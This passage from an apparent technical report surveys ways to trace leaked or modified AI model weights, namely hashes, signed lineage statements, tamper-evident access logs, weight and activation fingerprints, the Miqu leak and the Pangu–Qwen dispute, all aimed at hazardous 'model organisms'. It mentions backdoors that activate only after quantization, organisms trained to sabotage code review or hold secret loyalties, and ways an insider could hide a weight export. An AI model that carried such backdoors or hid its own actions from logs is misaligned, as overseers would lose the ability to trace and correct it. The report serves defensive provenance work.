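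The partial match in the second row can mislead an investigator. MO-0147 comes from Qwen3-14B, and a small adapter may alter weights in only one of the two files. The other file could then be identical to one that anyone can make from the public Qwen model, so a match on it would prove only that the two models share a base. The registry should therefore mark any hash that also matches a file from the parent model.

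An investigator who has the original can sometimes match it to a copy whose file hash has changed. A plain format conversion only rearranges the numbers, so loading both models and comparing their weights is enough. Sharif proposes hashing the weights in a fixed order instead of hashing the files. Such a hash would also stay the same if someone edited a label inside a Safetensors header. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main software for the OpenSSF format, could hash only files and parts of files. For a quantized copy, the investigator can quantize the original with the same tool and settings and check whether the hashes match. This works only if the investigator guesses the tool and settings correctly and the tool produces the same output every time. After retraining, no hash will match, and the investigator needs a similarity measure that tolerates changed weights.

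### Signed statements of derivation

Tracking a modified model is much easier if the person who changes it records the change. CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model again after every fine-tune, distillation or quantization. If the university partner made MO-0151, the four-bit version of MO-0147, the partner could sign a statement that links the two files.

Under Sharif's draft, such a statement would contain the hash and signature of the original weights, the hash of the quantized file, the quantization method and tool, and the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer could indicate tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. So even a truthful statement of descent doesn't establish that the hazard is unchanged. The proposal was an individual's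 draft, not a standard, and it expired on October 2, 2026.

A fine-tuned model could have the same kind of statement, with a hash of the training data added. Anyone who received the last model in a chain could then follow the hashes back to MO-0147.

The signer might name a false parent. CoSAI argues that people will stop trusting a signer they catch lying, but this is weak protection against someone who signs only once. Two papers propose stronger checks. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer produces a cryptographic proof of which data and updates went into the model. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), a trusted authority tests a claimed parent against the weights. Neither method helps much with someone who makes no claim, because the first needs the trainer to produce the proof and the second relies on models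 and evidence that the claimant submits.

The chain therefore ends at the first user who does not cooperate. If someone fine-tunes MO-0151 and uploads the result without a signed statement, the new weight files will not match anything in the registry. Later users can't repair the break by signing their own statements, because those statements lead back only as far as the unsigned upload.

Such a break can happen without bad intentions. In the GitHub discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean describes a model that passes from its maker through Hugging Face to a company's internal registry. The company's security team might keep all, some or none of the earlier statements. If the maker's signature also covers those statements, deleting any of them invalidates the signature, so the team has to drop the signature too. *Atlas* (2025) would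 have the training software record changes as they happen. This would prevent many careless gaps, though people could still choose other software.

### Transfer records and access logs

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who has it, so a laboratory also needs a transfer record for each copy it sends out. Nobody seems to have published a standard form for weights, but the biosafety form is easy to adapt. Here is an invented record for the copy of MO-0147 that went to the university partner.

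| Field | Transfer of April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sender | The originating laboratory's registrar |
| Recipient | The university partner, with one named researcher answerable for the copy |
| Hash | The root hash of MO-0147 and the hash of each file |
| Purpose | To test whether automated code reviewers notice the sabotage |
| Conditions | One offline server, four named users, deletion by June 30, 2026 |
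| Onward transfer | None. Other laboratories must ask the originator, and the rule also covers modified versions |
| Receipt | The recipient recomputed the hashes and signed on April 21 |

The hash makes this record more exact than its biological equivalent. The recipient can use it to check that every bit arrived correctly, and if both sides sign the record, neither can later claim that it concerned a different file. The onward-transfer rule is especially important for weights because they are easy to copy.

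Every recipient of the same files has the same hashes. If the laboratory sent MO-0147 to ten partners and an exact copy appeared online, the hashes would show only that it came from the laboratory or one of the partners. Putting a different mark in each partner's copy could narrow down the source.

A transfer record covers only declared transfers. An access log records who opened or exported which file, when, from which machine and to what destination. It should distinguish reads from exports. A server reads all the weights every time it starts the model, so hundreds of reads may be routine, but a single 30-gigabyte export to an unknown address at night is unusual. The log covers only the laboratory's own systems, so the partner needs one as well.

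### How a log can expose deleted entries

The administrator who runs the log may also be the person best placed to steal weights. They could export MO-0147 and then delete the entry that recorded the export. In an ordinary log, the deletion might go unnoticed. A tamper-evident log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single root hash, much as a manifest does for a model's files, so deleting an entry changes the root hash.

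transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. The software hashes each record $L_i$ to get $h_i$, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

$$R_4 = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

Suppose record 3 is the export. If the administrator deletes it, the root of the remaining three records becomes $H(H(h_1,h_2), h_4)$, which differs from $R_4$. Adding a fake record to bring the count back to four wouldn't restore $R_4$, because the fake record's hash would differ from $h_3$.

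This works only if someone outside the administrator's control has saved $R_4$. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends saving earlier roots with the number of entries in the log at the time. The university partner could keep these records for the laboratory.

The root also changes whenever the log grows, so the partner needs a way to tell growth from tampering. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a consistency proof, a few hashes from inside the tree that show the new log is the old one with entries added at the end. For a log with a million entries, about twenty hashes are enough, and the partner never has to see the entries. A failed proof shows that someone altered the log but doesn't restore the deleted entry.

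In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest and that auditors will keep challenging it. Their design protects only the events logged before the operator turned dishonest. After that, the operator can write false entries or record nothing. An administrator could also remove an entry before anyone saves a root that includes it, so the laboratory should send out roots often. Auditors should compare their roots in case the operator shows them different versions of the log. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the paper measured more than 1,750 events per second.

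Sigstore keeps a similar public log of signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can watch this log to catch a rogue employee who signs a model in its name. A laboratory with a secret organism can use the software with a private log instead.

### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, a leak from the French AI company Mistral tested how well people could trace unlabeled weights, though the model was an ordinary commercial one, not a hazardous research model.

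Around January 28, a user called miqudev posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Its model card, *miqu 70b*, listed the prompt format as "Mistral" but did not include the model's origin. The repository, *miqu-1-70b*, contained three quantized files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. The same day, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan.

According to VentureBeat, the model attracted attention because it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Its prompt format and performance suggested that it came from Mistral, and one researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". These clues didn't prove much, since any developer can adopt another company's prompt format. People also disagreed about whether Mistral, an employee or a customer had leaked the model.

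Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to January 31 that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed it "quite openly".

Mistral did not try to suppress the files. Mensch proposed an edit to the model card with the title "Might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no apparent plan to remove the model. Removal would probably not have stopped the files from circulating. When a Hub user asked in *Ethical issue(s)* for the files to be removed, others promised to upload them again or share them by torrent. The original repository was still online about a year later.

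By then people had built many models from Miqu. The user 152334H, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, converted the five-bit file to sixteen bits and rearranged it for PyTorch, which made it much easier to modify. The conversion could not restore the precision that quantization had removed. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a fine-tune of the converted model. *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024), published by February 29, blends the converted model's weights with another model's, and *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates blocks of layers from Miqu and a model called lzlv. The user wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, stacked three overlapping 40-layer sections of Miqu to make a larger, 120-layer model.

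Hashes of the files that Mistral sent to customers would have let the company confirm the leak within minutes, if the employee posted a file unchanged. A commenter in *Might consider attribution* suspected that someone had made the smaller files by quantizing the model again, in which case only the largest file would have matched. The hashes would not have matched 152334H's conversion or anything made from it. If Mistral had signed the model, the public could have confirmed its origin without waiting for Mensch, but only if the employee had posted the signature too.

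Several users voluntarily published the information a derivation statement would contain, but without signatures. On the page for the 103-billion-weight model, for example, wolfram credited the conversion, the leaked repository and Mistral. The chain of credits was incomplete because miqudev, at its start, named no source.

A transfer record would have listed the customers who had the model, though the list might have been long if Mistral distributed it "quite openly". The customer's access log might have identified the employee who exported the files, and a tamper-evident log would have made it harder for that employee to hide the entry. Mistral's access log would have shown only an authorized delivery. Mensch's statement suggests that Mistral had traced the leak to a particular customer, but he didn't explain how or say whether the watermark differed between customers.

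A leaked model organism would probably be harder to trace than Miqu was. People investigated Miqu because it was unusually good, and those who built models from it had little reason to hide that, since other users admired it. MO-0147 would attract much less attention, so few people would ask where it came from, and anyone who knowingly built on it would have a good reason not to say so.

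## Fingerprints that tie a model to its base

Fine-tuning a copy of MO-0147 changes its hash, so it no longer matches the registry. But the new weights will still be very close to the old ones, and an investigator who has the original can measure how close. A fingerprint is a feature a model already has that investigators can measure to find out where the model came from, so it works even if nobody signed or marked the model.

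### Why a fine-tune stays close to its base

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights and changes them a lot. Fine-tuning starts with trained weights, changes them in small steps and usually needs little data. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning it into the chat model Vicuna 1.5 took another 370 million, about 0.02% as many. Companies that train models separately start from different random weights, so their final weights are usually unrelated even if the models have the same design and give similar answers.

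The simplest way to compare two sets of weights is to treat each as one long list of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculate the cosine between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with only four weights:

| Model | Weights | Cosine with the base |
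|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 0.31, −0.19, 0.10, 0.38 | 0.293 / 0.2932 ≈ 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | 0.20, 0.40, −0.30, 0.10 | −0.01 / 0.30 ≈ −0.03 |

With four weights, two unrelated models could easily have a high cosine by chance. With $n$ random weights, the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0014 for half a million weights. So a cosine of even 0.5 between two real models is very unlikely to be an accident.

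The cosine also shows roughly how large the weight difference is. If fine-tuning leaves the overall size of the weights about the same, the difference is about $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ times as large as the base. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Nous-Hermes, so the difference was about 2% as large as the base.

A model modified with a rank-1 adapter would have a cosine similarity of practically 1 with its base, whether or not the adapter made it misaligned. To distinguish models derived from the same base, one therefore has to examine the weight difference more closely.

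### Signals in the weights

HuRef, a method from 2023, relies on the finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weights. Its basic measure is the cosine above, taken over all the weights at once. This measure works well on quantized models because rounding changes each weight only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of 0.998 between a four-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the full-precision original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

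The cosine depends on each weight being in the same place in both models. If someone removes whole rows of a matrix to make the model smaller, the weights no longer line up. Reordering the neurons also misaligns them, even though it doesn't change the model's answers. HuRef has a second measure, which combines weights from the last two layers into products that reordering should not affect. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it gave 0.98 for a reordered Mistral and 0.99 for a reordered Qwen, but only 0.19 for a reordered Llama 2.

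A cruder method compares only how widely the weights in each attention matrix are spread around their average. (Attention is the part of each layer that lets the model relate one word to others.) Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated this spread for the four attention matrices in each layer, which gave each model four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and correlated those of one model with those of another.

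Reordering doesn't change the spread of a matrix, and the team could stretch a short curve to compare models with different numbers of layers. The curves of Llama 3.1 70B and a fine-tune by NVIDIA were almost identical. But a curve contains very little information, so unrelated models can have similar ones. If the spread in one model's four layers is 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and in another's 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 3.1, the correlation is 0.99 simply because both curves rise. Real models have dozens of layers and bumpier curves, which makes chance matches less likely, but a high correlation is still more likely to occur by chance than a high cosine.

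*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares models using the singular values of their weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the singular values are the amounts of stretching. GhostSpec compares the large singular values because earlier research found that they stay stable during fine-tuning, which mostly affects the directions with small ones.

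It takes them from products of attention matrices and not from single matrices. Someone could double the "query" matrix $W_q$ and halve the "key" matrix $W_k$ without changing the model's answers. This would change the singular values of each matrix, but the product would stay the same:

$$(2W_q)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}W_k\right)^{T}=W_qW_k^{T}$$

Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs of models. Llemma, a mathematics model that started as Llama 2 and was trained on another 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.95 for similarity to Llama 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Llama 2 that was retrained after 70% of its weights were removed scored 0.97. The method classified nearly all the pairs correctly, but the team chose the cutoff that worked best on those same pairs, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

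GhostSpec compares singular values and ignores the directions associated with them, so it can't distinguish two quite different matrices that have the same singular values. This may explain some surprisingly high scores between unrelated models, such as 0.78 for Meta's Llama 2 13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 14B.

### Activations and the random starting point

Zhang and colleagues' REEF compares two models' activations, the numbers that one layer produces when a model processes text. The investigator records both models' activations on the same set of about 200 questions. For each model, the software makes a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of questions. It then scores the similarity of the two tables from 0 to 1. Because REEF compares tables, the models can have layers of different widths, and reordering the neurons doesn't change the score.

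Llemma scored 0.996 with Llama 2, while unrelated models scored about 0.22 at the same layer. Even a version of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 billion weights scored 0.94. However, the investigator has to run both models, and unrelated models sometimes produce similar tables. When Wang and colleagues applied REEF to Mistral 7B, an unrelated Yi model scored 0.83 and a real descendant, expanded to 11 billion weights, scored 0.85. A cutoff that works for Llama 2 would therefore fail for Mistral.

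*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of the random numbers from which training began. A model strongly favors certain tokens even before training, when one would expect its output to be more or less random. One untrained model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for about 10% of random inputs. When the researchers changed the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, the token predicted most often also changed.

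Their method, SeedPrint, looks for what remains of these preferences after training:

1. Both models process the same random inputs.
2. The software finds the positions in the last hidden layer with the highest average values in each model, and keeps those that both models share.
3. For each shared position, it checks whether the two models' values rise and fall together across the inputs.
4. It compares these correlations with those from pure random numbers and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated.

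A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match in SeedPrint. In tests on small models trained on the same data in the same order, SeedPrint matched each trained model to its own starting point and rejected the others. It also matched five descendants of Llama 2 7B. The trace weakens with further training: the p-value was about $10^{-41}$ after 5 million tokens of fine-tuning, but 0.002 for Code Llama, which had 500 billion. About two in a thousand unrelated models would score that well by chance, which would mean thousands of false matches when searching a site with millions of models.

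All fine-tunes of a base also share its starting point, so SeedPrint can't tell MO-0147 from its harmless siblings.

### How the signals hold up under further training

Li and colleagues also compared the methods directly. They trained a small model on web text, then trained it further on either children's stories or computer code. For each kind of text, they also made a decoy with the same training but a different random start. A good fingerprint should give the real descendant a high score and the decoy a low one.

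| Further training | Model | Layer spread | REEF | Weight cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | Descendant | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.999 |
| Children's stories | Decoy | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.332 |
| Computer code | Descendant | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Computer code | Decoy | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.301 |

After training on code, REEF gave the decoy a slightly higher score than the real descendant. Layer spread made the opposite mistake with the children's stories and gave the decoy 0.950. Li and colleagues also count the weight cosine as a failure on code because 0.585 is low, but it still ranked the descendant well above the decoy. SeedPrint got all four right. These models had only 12 layers, though, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights. Training on code was also a large change compared with what the small model had learned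 before, and a typical organism changes its base much less.

Published scores for the same well-known models can differ enormously. These are weight cosines between Llama 2 7B and three of its descendants, as reported by the teams behind three rival methods:

| Descendant | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 0.03 | 1.00 | Not given |
| Code Llama | 0.01 | 0.69 | Not given |
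| Llemma | 0.01 | Not given | 0.51 |

Nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy. One possible cause is that a fine-tune added a few entries to the model's vocabulary. If the software joins all the weights into a single list, extra entries near the beginning shift every later weight out of position, and the cosine falls almost to zero. Comparing the models one matrix at a time would avoid this. The first column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that 1.8 billion tokens of mathematics training, the amount WizardMath had, erase a model's fingerprint.

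A shared test set would make such disagreements easier to find. In 2025, Shao and colleagues built one called LeaFBench. It has 149 versions of well-known models and covers 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, quantization and changing the system prompt, the last of which does not alter the weights.

### A tool for checking many models

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA lets an investigator search the Hugging Face Hub for descendants of a dangerous checkpoint without downloading every model in full. It reads samples from fixed places in the weight files. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. At that speed, a hundred computers could check all 2.9 million repositories on the Hub in about 40 days.

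The tool combines four signals into a probability that the suspect descends from a given base: the weight cosine, the spread in each layer, the singular values, and a comparison of small lists of scaling factors and offsets. It reports a match above 0.90 and only suggestive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parent model. They scored 13 of these against eight possible parents, and modelDNA picked the right one every time. None of the 107 pairs they drew from different model families produced a false match. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong pair was 0.66.

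This is a small study in which two independent authors tested their own tool. It found no false matches in 107 pairs, so by the $3/n$ rule the false-match rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag 29,000 repositories in a search of the whole Hub. The pairs also leave out wrong parents from the right family, such as a later version of the same Mistral model, and those matches are some of the most important mistakes for a hazard registry to avoid.

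The remaining two models were harder to match, and the paper reports them separately. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR, which its makers built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The other was a four-bit model in a format that modelDNA can't unpack. The tool gave no verdict on it but still ranked the true parent first.

modelDNA is better at finding the parent than at working out what somebody did to it. It classified Nous-Hermes as a quantized copy of Llama 2, because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. At four bits or fewer, rounding errors and light fine-tuning have similar effects on the cosine. An investigator could therefore confuse MO-0151, the untested four-bit copy of MO-0147, with MO-0152, the version retrained to remove the behavior. The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge, but it can't detect distillation.

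### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its rival Alibaba. The accusation appeared in the paper by Yoon and colleagues that introduced the layer-spread method. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", a model that has many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary one into the experts and training the result further, a process called upcycling. The group claimed that Huawei had upcycled Qwen while saying it had trained Pangu from scratch.

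Their main evidence was the correlation between the two models' curves, which averaged 0.927 across the four types of attention matrix (0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973). Most pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves survived a known case of upcycling, in which Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts.

Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen. The group's online repository then disappeared, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the press was covering the dispute. They add that people argued for days over the figure of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the baseline for unrelated models.

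Even with the background, the Pangu score is less conclusive than it looks. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to establish how often unrelated models would exceed 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the top of that range is close to the Pangu score. The decoy trained on children's stories scored 0.950 despite a different random start. It was far smaller than Pangu, but it had the same design and nearly the same training data as the model it matched. Two large companies might also choose similar designs and data, though probably not as similar as these.

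Wang and colleagues later examined the models with GhostSpec. Pangu scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with a mathematics model that NVIDIA had made from it. Alibaba's own coding version of Qwen2.5-14B scored lower with the original, at 0.87. These scores support the accusation because GhostSpec measures something different from layer spread. But the two tests aren't fully independent, since both use the attention weights, and GhostSpec has also given high scores to apparently unrelated models. Wang and colleagues concluded only that there was a potential connection that needed further evidence to confirm.

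A shared origin seems to explain the two results better, but they don't prove it. Yoon and colleagues went much further and accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report, but a correlation between weights can't establish that. SeedPrint would be a useful next test because it looks for a common starting point and, at least in small models, wasn't misled by similar training data.

A laboratory accusing someone of spreading a dangerous checkpoint would face the same difficulties. It should publish the scores of many unrelated models along with the suspect's, and give others what they need to repeat the comparison. It would have an advantage over the people who investigated Pangu, because most organisms are light fine-tunes. Comparing the suspect's weights directly with the base's would usually give a cosine similarity close to 1, leaving little doubt about the base.

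### Identifying a model from its answers

All these methods require the weights. If a company offers a suspicious model only through its servers, the investigator has to rely on the model's answers.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) found that very short answers carry some information about a model's family. He asked 165 models to name things like a random number, a color or an animal, in four languages, and usually repeated each question 30 times. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.

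He then compared how often each model gave each answer and assigned every model to the family of its nearest neighbor. This identified the right family for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the set, compared with 18.4% by chance. The survey cost less than $35, so it is a cheap way to choose which models to examine first, but it would be wrong far too often to justify a warning.

Heavy training after the base stage can also erase the signal. One of NVIDIA's models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Answers can also vary with the company serving the model. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering supposedly the same model, the answers differed about as much as those of two different models. Possible reasons include quantization and an outdated or substituted model.

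A more accurate method is to look for unusual mistakes that a suspect model shares with its possible base. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with a large set of multiple-choice questions and the model whose descendants they want to find. They keep the questions to which this model gives the same wrong answer even when they reorder the options. They then discard the questions on which unrelated models make the same mistake, and ask the suspect model the rest.

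In one example, the researchers built the test from Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the base model on 39 of 40 questions. A small Qwen3 model, which they treated as unrelated, matched the base on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was smaller: the tuned version matched on 32 and the Qwen3 model on 21.

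Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That is accurate enough to test a particular suspected model but not to search widely. If 20 of 10,000 models descended from the source, Stemma would flag about 18 of them, along with about 100 unrelated models. Stemma also assumes that the company running the suspected model doesn't try to recognize the questions or change the answers, so the results don't cover deliberate evasion.

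Stemma requires detailed access to the original model, including the probabilities it assigns to each option, so a laboratory should prepare the questions while it still has the checkpoint. The registry entry could then include the questions, though the registrar should keep them confidential for the same reason as the trigger.

### A fingerprint that depends on safety training

Most public chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses this learned behavior as a fingerprint. Xu and Sheng gave each model about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction inside the model, called a refusal vector, and averaged it over most of the layers. They then compared models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors.

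In the first results, the method matched all 76 derivatives to the correct one of six base families. Quantized models scored at least 0.97 against their bases, fine-tunes between 0.68 and 0.93, and merges between 0.67 and 0.79. Separately trained models scored close to zero.

But the organisms in a hazard registry may be the ones whose safety training no longer works normally. Xu and Sheng tested only two such models, which other people had altered to stop them from refusing. The models scored 0.47 and 0.50, above the researchers' suggested cutoff of 0.2, so both would still have counted as matches, but two models are far too few to show that the method is reliable for such models. Part of the drop in score may also come from a difference between versions, since both models came from Llama 3 while the paper lists Llama 3.1 as the base.

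Xu and Sheng suggest that a low score could indicate that someone has tampered with a model's safety training. This seems doubtful, because harmless changes can also lower the score. A version of Llama 3.1 with many of its weights removed scored only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same model, lower than either of the altered models scored against the base. An organism could also keep a normal refusal vector. For example, MO-0147, the dishonest code reviewer, might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

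HuRef and REEF also identified every family correctly in a smaller comparison of 48 derivatives, and neither depends on how a model handles harmful requests. So there is little reason to rely on refusal vectors to trace an organism. Before using any fingerprint, a laboratory should test it on organisms whose base models it already knows, including some trained to stop refusing, because a fingerprint that scores perfectly on ordinary chat models may not do so on organisms.

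## Telling a dangerous fine-tune from benign models of the same base

Even a perfect test of descent from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct would give the same result for an AuditBench model with a secret loyalty and a harmless homework helper fine-tuned from the same base. Other popular bases have the same problem. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B. To find the dangerous ones, an investigator has to examine what fine-tuning changed, which is usually a very small part of the model.

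### How alike related models look from outside

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is". For each sentence, they recorded the 20 tokens the model was most likely to produce next, as read from a layer near the end. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens their lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. For example, two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens have a score of 10/30, or 0.33.

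The researchers then tried to find the parents of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For the Llama-based model with 8 billion weights, the closest match was a sibling, Meta's chat version of the same parent, which scored 0.32 while the parent scored 0.29.

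When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from the list, the top candidate was still a relative from the same developer in all five cases. If a suspect's real parent was an unregistered, harmless model, a registry that always reported the closest match would likewise return the nearest registered relative, which might be an organism.

The scores also differ little between a copy of a model and a closely related model. A four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.82 against the original, while the base model from which Alibaba made the original scored 0.81.

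Longer answers contain more information, but they still don't reliably distinguish models from the same family. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer. With eight models from eight families, accuracy was 81%, compared with 12.5% by chance. With pairs of Llama models, it was only 61% to 72%, compared with 50% by chance.

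Those Llama models differed in size or generation, so models fine-tuned from the same base could be even harder to tell apart. To test more closely related models, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, then varied the adapter's strength. The stronger the adapter, the easier it was to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the base. But the classifier did little better than chance at separating most versions from the next weaker one.

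An investigator could improve these odds by collecting many answers. If the classifier is right 61% of the time on single answers and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers will be right about 99% of the time. However, the classifier must be trained on samples from every candidate, so it can only choose among models the investigator already has. It would assign an answer from an unregistered model to the candidate whose answers were most similar.

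### Subtracting the base

With access to the weights, an investigator can remove most of what siblings share by subtracting the base model and comparing only the weight differences. Here is an invented example with four weights, in which the base is 0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40:

| Model | Weights | Weight difference | Cosine of weights with the organism's | Cosine of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
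| Organism | 0.31, −0.19, 0.10, 0.38 | 0.01, 0.01, 0, −0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of the organism, fine-tuned further | 0.315, −0.19, 0.105, 0.38 | 0.015, 0.01, 0.005, −0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| Harmless sibling | 0.31, −0.21, 0.12, 0.40 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0 | 0.999 | 0 |

Comparing full weights gives nearly the same cosine for the organism's descendant and the harmless sibling, but comparing their differences from the base separates them easily. For two real siblings, the cosine between these differences would probably not be exactly 0, because both models may have learned some of the same things, such as how to format an answer.

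Subtraction requires the right base. If the investigator subtracts an earlier version of the model, the result also includes everything the developer changed between versions. The fingerprints that tie a model to its base are therefore a useful first step, though they can't identify the dangerous fine-tune by themselves.

If the registry contains a model organism to compare with, the cosine similarity between the two models' weight differences from the base may be enough to identify a dangerous fine-tune. Otherwise, the investigator has to work out what several billion small weight changes do.

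### What activation differences reveal

One approach is to run the base and the fine-tune on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. The software takes each model's activations at the middle layer, subtracts the base's from the fine-tune's, and averages the result for each of the five positions.
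3. It translates each average difference into a list of the tokens it most resembles.
4. It adds an enlarged version of the difference to the fine-tune's activations while the model answers everyday questions. This exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the web texts had nothing to do with finance. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended tripling the risk. The researchers suspect overfitting, because all the training examples concerned one subject and the model could reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time.

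To measure how informative these traces are, they gave them to GPT-5, let it ask both models up to five questions, and had it describe the fine-tuning. They tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six came from the emergent-misalignment collection, six had been trained to hide a word in a game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5.

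| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For an emergent-misalignment model, the investigator could earn it by identifying either the subject of the advice or that the advice was bad. Someone who knows only that a model learned about medicine can't tell a model trained to give bad advice from a useful medical assistant. The method also worked on models that had learned false facts about baking cakes, so a readable trace shows what a model was trained on but not that it is dangerous.

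The main results measure how well GPT-5 described model organisms, not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless fine-tune. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, which is encouraging. But training on a subject area left a partly readable trace, though weaker than those in the organisms, so an investigator searching among fine-tunes of the same base would also find traces in harmless specialist models.

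Minder and colleagues also tried subtracting the original base model instead of the chat version that the organisms were fine-tuned from. On five false facts in each of two models, GPT-5 did about as well as it had with the chat version. The method may therefore depend less on a complete record of a model's parents than a direct comparison of weight differences would.

### The main directions of a weight difference

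Zhong and Raghunathan started from the weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed a matrix with a rank-1 adapter. The change then has the form $\Delta W = \sigma\,u v^T$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers of length 1 and $\sigma$ is a single number. When the matrix receives an activation $a$, the change adds

$$\Delta W a = \sigma\,(v\cdot a)\,u$$

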